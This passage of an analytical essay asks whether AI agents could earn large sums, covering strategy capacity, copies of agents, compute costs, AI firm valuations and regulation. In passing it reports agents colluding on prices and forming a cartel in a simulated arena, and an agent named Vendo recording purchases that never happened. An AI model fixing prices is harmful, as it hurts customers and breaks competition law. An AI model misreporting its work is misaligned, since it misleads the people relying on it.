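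An agent's instructions can also give it an advantage. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, agents prompted to consider their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans won 1.5 times the market share of agents that ran the same model with standard prompts. A rival who saw such a prompt could quickly copy it, but operators can keep prompts secret.

Control over something scarce may last longer. In the Arena, Opus 5 became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. In June, Andon Labs had seen Fable 5 plan much the same thing to make a rival depend on it for supplies.

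Some experimental evidence indicates that this can separate agents that start out equal. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran simulated worlds of six identical agents that needed paid tasks to keep going and elected one agent to office. In half of the worlds in the main comparison, the winner handed out the tasks. In the other half, the office had no power and the system assigned tasks at random. Inequality between the agents, measured as an average of two Gini coefficients, was 0.085 higher when the winner controlled the work. The difference is modest and comes from twelve small worlds, but it suggests that agents running on the same model won't necessarily share the income equally. This gives some support to the windfall reading if the question is whether any agent will get rich.

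### How much money a strategy can use

Even an agent without rivals may run out of profitable things to do with its money. Suppose it has found a way to buy assets cheaply and earn 20% a year on them. Its purchases push the price up and its sales push the price down, just as a large sale drains a thin pool of tokens. If every $5 million it invests costs one percentage point of return, then

annual return = 20% − capital / $500 million

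| Capital | Return | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20.0% | $2,000 |
| $1 million | 19.8% | $198,000 |
| $10 million | 18.0% | $1.8 million |
| $50 million | 10.0% | $5 million |
| $100 million | 0% | $0 |

The strategy never makes more than $5 million a year. An operator who tried it with $10,000 could not know this, because at that size the agent's effect on prices costs only 20 cents a year. The same $2,000 profit could come from a market that can absorb only $100,000 or from one that can absorb billions.

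Size also has advantages. A larger business can buy at wholesale prices, spread its fixed costs over more sales and pay for data that a small one can't afford. These advantages wouldn't rescue the strategy in the table, but they could make a shop more profitable as it grew.

An agent can also avoid the limit by making copies of itself. Human investors would seldom bother with a method that earns $2,000 a year, but half a million copies of an agent could each find a different small market and together make $1 billion a year. Each copy would have only one job, which suits current models. Lichtenberg describes how an agent named Vendo, handling dozens of simultaneous requests from Fortune's staff, recorded items as bought when they weren't and then ordered everything the night before the event. Twenty-five separate agents might have done better if somebody had kept them from ordering the same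 things.

There will probably be enough agents for this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the current expansion of data centres could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them. Half a million separate markets would be harder to find. A thousand copies trading the same mispriced share are in effect one large trader, and agents that share a model tend to make the same choices, as when the agents in DX Terminal Pro crowded into the same coins. Other operators can also use their own copies to search for small markets.

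Who earns the money depends partly on how varied the markets are. When Chiu and colleagues filled their platform with agents that acted at random and could each take many jobs at once, the Gini coefficient of the results fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. The agent with the best reputation could take nearly everything when there was only one type, but different agents led in different niches when there were many. The owner of a large group of copies would therefore need to build a separate reputation in each niche, which takes time and money.

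### What falling model costs do

Entering a market worth $2,000 a year makes sense only if the agent costs less than that to run. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $100 would cost about $7.70 a year later and 59 cents a year after that. The decline is about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

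Falling compute prices can make a large difference to a losing business. Assuming $2,000 of compute, the five businesses that Claude Fable 5.2 ran in MMM-Bench would have needed a conversion rate of about 9% to break even. A year of price falls at the average rate would cut the compute cost to about $154 and the break-even rate to 4.5%, close to the 4% typical for websites run by people. Cheaper compute could not bring the rate below 4.2%, because the rest of the money went on advertising and other expenses. With the same price falls, a café whose agent costs $65 a day to run would save about $60 a day but still have to pay the barista.

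Every rival gets these savings too. Suppose a person charges $100 for a report that costs him $90 in time, and an agent can write an equally good one for $20 of compute. If only one agent offers the service, it can charge $89 and keep $69. Petersson expects firms like this, with no human staff, to undercut existing companies. If the compute costs $1.54 a year later, a lone agent could keep more than $87. But if ten operators run the same model, they may bid the price down to $2, which gives customers nearly all of the benefit and leaves the operator 46 cents per report.

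The best time for an agent to earn money is after it becomes good enough for a job and before others notice. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies may similarly charge a premium for each new level of performance until competitors catch up.

An operator also can't always wait for prices to fall, since customers may prefer rivals who use the latest model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive. An operator who always upgrades might therefore never see its costs fall.

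The 13-fold figure may not carry over to a shop. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases it on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Retries, checks and human approval may not get cheaper as quickly. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy that could end. Even if the true rate is only fivefold, compute is still the bottleneck easing fastest without any effort from operators.

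### Trillions for AI companies

The strongest evidence for the windfall reading is how much money investors have already put into AI. Tomlin (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX are worth more than 1,000 top cryptos*, reports that at the beginning of December 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had a market value of $1.87 trillion and Anthropic had one of $1.48 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its last funding round. Together the three companies are worth about $4.2 trillion, twice the value of the thousand largest cryptocurrencies.

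These are paper values, and SpaceX also has a rocket business. But the companies have raised and spent large amounts of real money. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week. If investors will fund this spending, they might also back an agent with a good record.

So far, investors have instead bought shares in AI developers. These companies are run by people, and shareholders can sue if the directors steal the profits. Those profits don't depend on agents earning anything, because operators pay for model usage either way. Bottleneck Labs paid for its seven agents' usage even though the agents made no sales. Developers could do well even if every agent lost money, for as long as operators kept paying to run them.

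Capital going to an agent itself is harder to define. The law doesn't let an AI own anything, so a definition based on legal ownership would rule out every case. A more useful test is to imagine replacing the founder and then the agent. If investors would stay after the founder left but withdraw their money if another model replaced the agent, they have invested in the agent. If the reverse is true, they have invested in a person who uses software.

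Investors in AI developers would fail this test because they expect those companies to replace their models every few months. Depositors in DX Terminal Pro come closer to passing, though they were openly gambling.

### Companies that claim to run without staff

In 2026 a few start-ups raised money by promising something closer to an AI business. One of them, Polsia, offers agents that build and run companies. Ben Cera founded it alone, and in May it raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation. Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that Cera said the firm was approaching $10 million in annual revenue with "one human" and "zero employees".

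Cera also said that Polsia's AI handled the fundraising by contacting investors, managing the inbox and negotiating terms. "I just showed up for signatures," he wrote, according to Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026). But GTMnow, which interviewed him, reports that the AI ran most of the process. *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* (Dina, 2026) reports that an agent fielded questions from more than 130 investors while Lyzr, a business software company, raised $100 million at a valuation of roughly $500 million.

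These rounds are decent evidence that investors don't mind dealing with an agent. They are weaker evidence that an agent can persuade investors, because a company that sells agents has a reason to use one in its own fundraising and to talk about it. An investor considering Polsia gets a demonstration of the product along with the offer, an advantage that a bakery's agent wouldn't have.

Polsia's revenue may be mostly what people pay it to run their companies. If so, it measures demand for agents, and the companies themselves could all be losing money. *Polsia raised $30M*, a hostile analysis of the firm, counts 118,683 companies on the platform, of which only 7,437 (6.3%) were active. The active count is probably about right, since it is close to the 7,600 in Noqta's headline. If revenue was $10 million a year, it came to roughly $1,300 for each active company.

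The same analysis disputes the revenue figure. It puts the growth in annual revenue at $347,000 in the last full week, down 61% from its peak, and argues that very little of the income will recur. It also alleges that human reviewers grade the AI's work and that Polsia's staff can override any of the companies. The analysis is plainly hostile, and some human checking would be sensible in a business of this kind. But if the allegations are true, people do some of the work, even if the payroll has "zero employees".

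Zero Human Playbook's *Polsia* makes the even bolder claim that the AI received 10% of the company's shares. At the May valuation, that stake would be worth $25 million on paper, in the same range as Truth Terminal's Fartcoin. But whoever held the shares on the AI's behalf would legally get the votes and any dividends.

By the replacement test, the $30 million most likely went to Cera's company, Polsia. Investors would probably worry if Cera left, because he is the only person there, but hardly notice if Polsia switched to a different model. The same goes for Naïve, a start-up that raised $28.5 million in August for a service that gives agents what they need to run whole businesses. Its investors are betting that other people will want to operate agents.

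Better evidence would be a company that an agent had run for a year, that had published accounts showing a profit after compute costs, and that had then sold a share to outside investors. More capable models could produce such a company fairly soon. Investors would still want an owner they could sue, so they would invest in a business run by an agent long before they could invest in the agent itself.

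### Tax, banks and regulators

Larger sums bring more attention. An operator whose website makes $200 a week may never hear from an official, but a bank is likely to ask questions when an account that normally receives $200 a month receives $200,000. In the United States, investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares have long had to publish their holdings every quarter, which also helps rivals copy their investments.

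Tax slows growth at any size, since the owner owes it on the agent's profits whether or not anyone checks. If an agent earns 10% a month on its capital and the owner pays tax on the profit at 21%, the federal rate for American corporations, the capital grows by 7.9% a month. Turning $10,000 into $1 billion then takes more than twelve and a half years instead of ten.

Some methods that work in a simulation would fail under scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena in February 2026, according to Futurism, and newer models have continued to do so. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted that price fixing could breach the Sherman Act, the main American law against it. Two vending machines with matching prices are unlikely to interest a prosecutor, but ten thousand would be much more likely to. Profit that an agent makes from collusion is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation.

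A business split among many copies of an agent may still draw the scrutiny given to a large one. Tax authorities can often treat companies under common control as one, and a bank that finds a problem with one agent's account may close all of the operator's accounts. A thousand small shops run by one operator could therefore lose their banking on the same day, a risk that separately owned shops don't share.

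Official scrutiny doesn't always shut a business down, though. Petersson told Fortune that Sweden's labour protection authorities inspected Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and that it passed. The café was tiny, so the inspectors presumably came because an AI was managing human staff, not because of the café's income.

Rules can even favour a large agent over a small one. If accountants, licences and legal advice cost $50,000 a year, they would more than use up a profit of $10,000 but take only 0.5% of a profit of $10 million. The hardest stage may be the middle one, when an agent earns enough to attract attention but too little to pay for this help. A better model could reduce these costs by doing much of the paperwork itself, but a person would still have to sign the tax return.
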